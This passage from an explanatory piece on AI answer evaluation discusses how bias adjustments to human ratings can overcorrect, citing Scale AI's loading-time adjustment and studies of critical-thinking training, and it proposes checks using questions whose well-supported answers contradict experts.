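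The developer also should not always cancel out a negative γ. If raters mark an answer down for falsely implying a cover-up, subtracting the negative γ would add those points back. The developer should leave the penalty in place unless the separate scores show that raters also marked down the answer's correct figures.

Adjusting for a bias can remove credit that an answer deserves. In Scale AI's ranking, users tended to prefer answers that took longer to load, so Scale AI adjusted for loading time. That adjustment alone moved the version of Claude Opus 4.1 that reasons at length before answering from 2nd place to 7th. But versions of Claude that reasoned at length did better on hard questions than versions that didn't. If some of the slower answers were better because the model had spent longer on them, the adjustment also removed credit for that improvement.

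Training can also overcorrect, by teaching people to doubt everything. Bishop and colleagues checked for this by including two good arguments among the bad ones. Students rated, from 1 to 7, how much reason each argument gave them to accept its conclusion. Right after the course, their ratings of the good arguments had not changed significantly. But among those who took the test 16 months later, the trained students' rating of one good argument fell from 5.89 before the course to 5.57, while the other students' rating stayed at about 6.3. Only 28 trained students took that later test, and the researchers can't tell whether the drop reflects excessive doubt or reasonable caution.

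Overcorrection can be avoided. *A large-scale study and six-month follow-up of an intervention* reports on Spanish high school students who were trained to recognise when one thing does not cause another. They became better at this and could still detect a real cause as well as untrained students could.

Some of the raters' practice questions should also have a well-supported answer that contradicts the experts, or raters may learn that the defiant answer is always wrong. The developer should keep a separate set of such questions, with plainly worded answers, and compare the results before and after training and adjustment. If an answer like the one that blamed bacteria starts to win less often, the correction is too strong.
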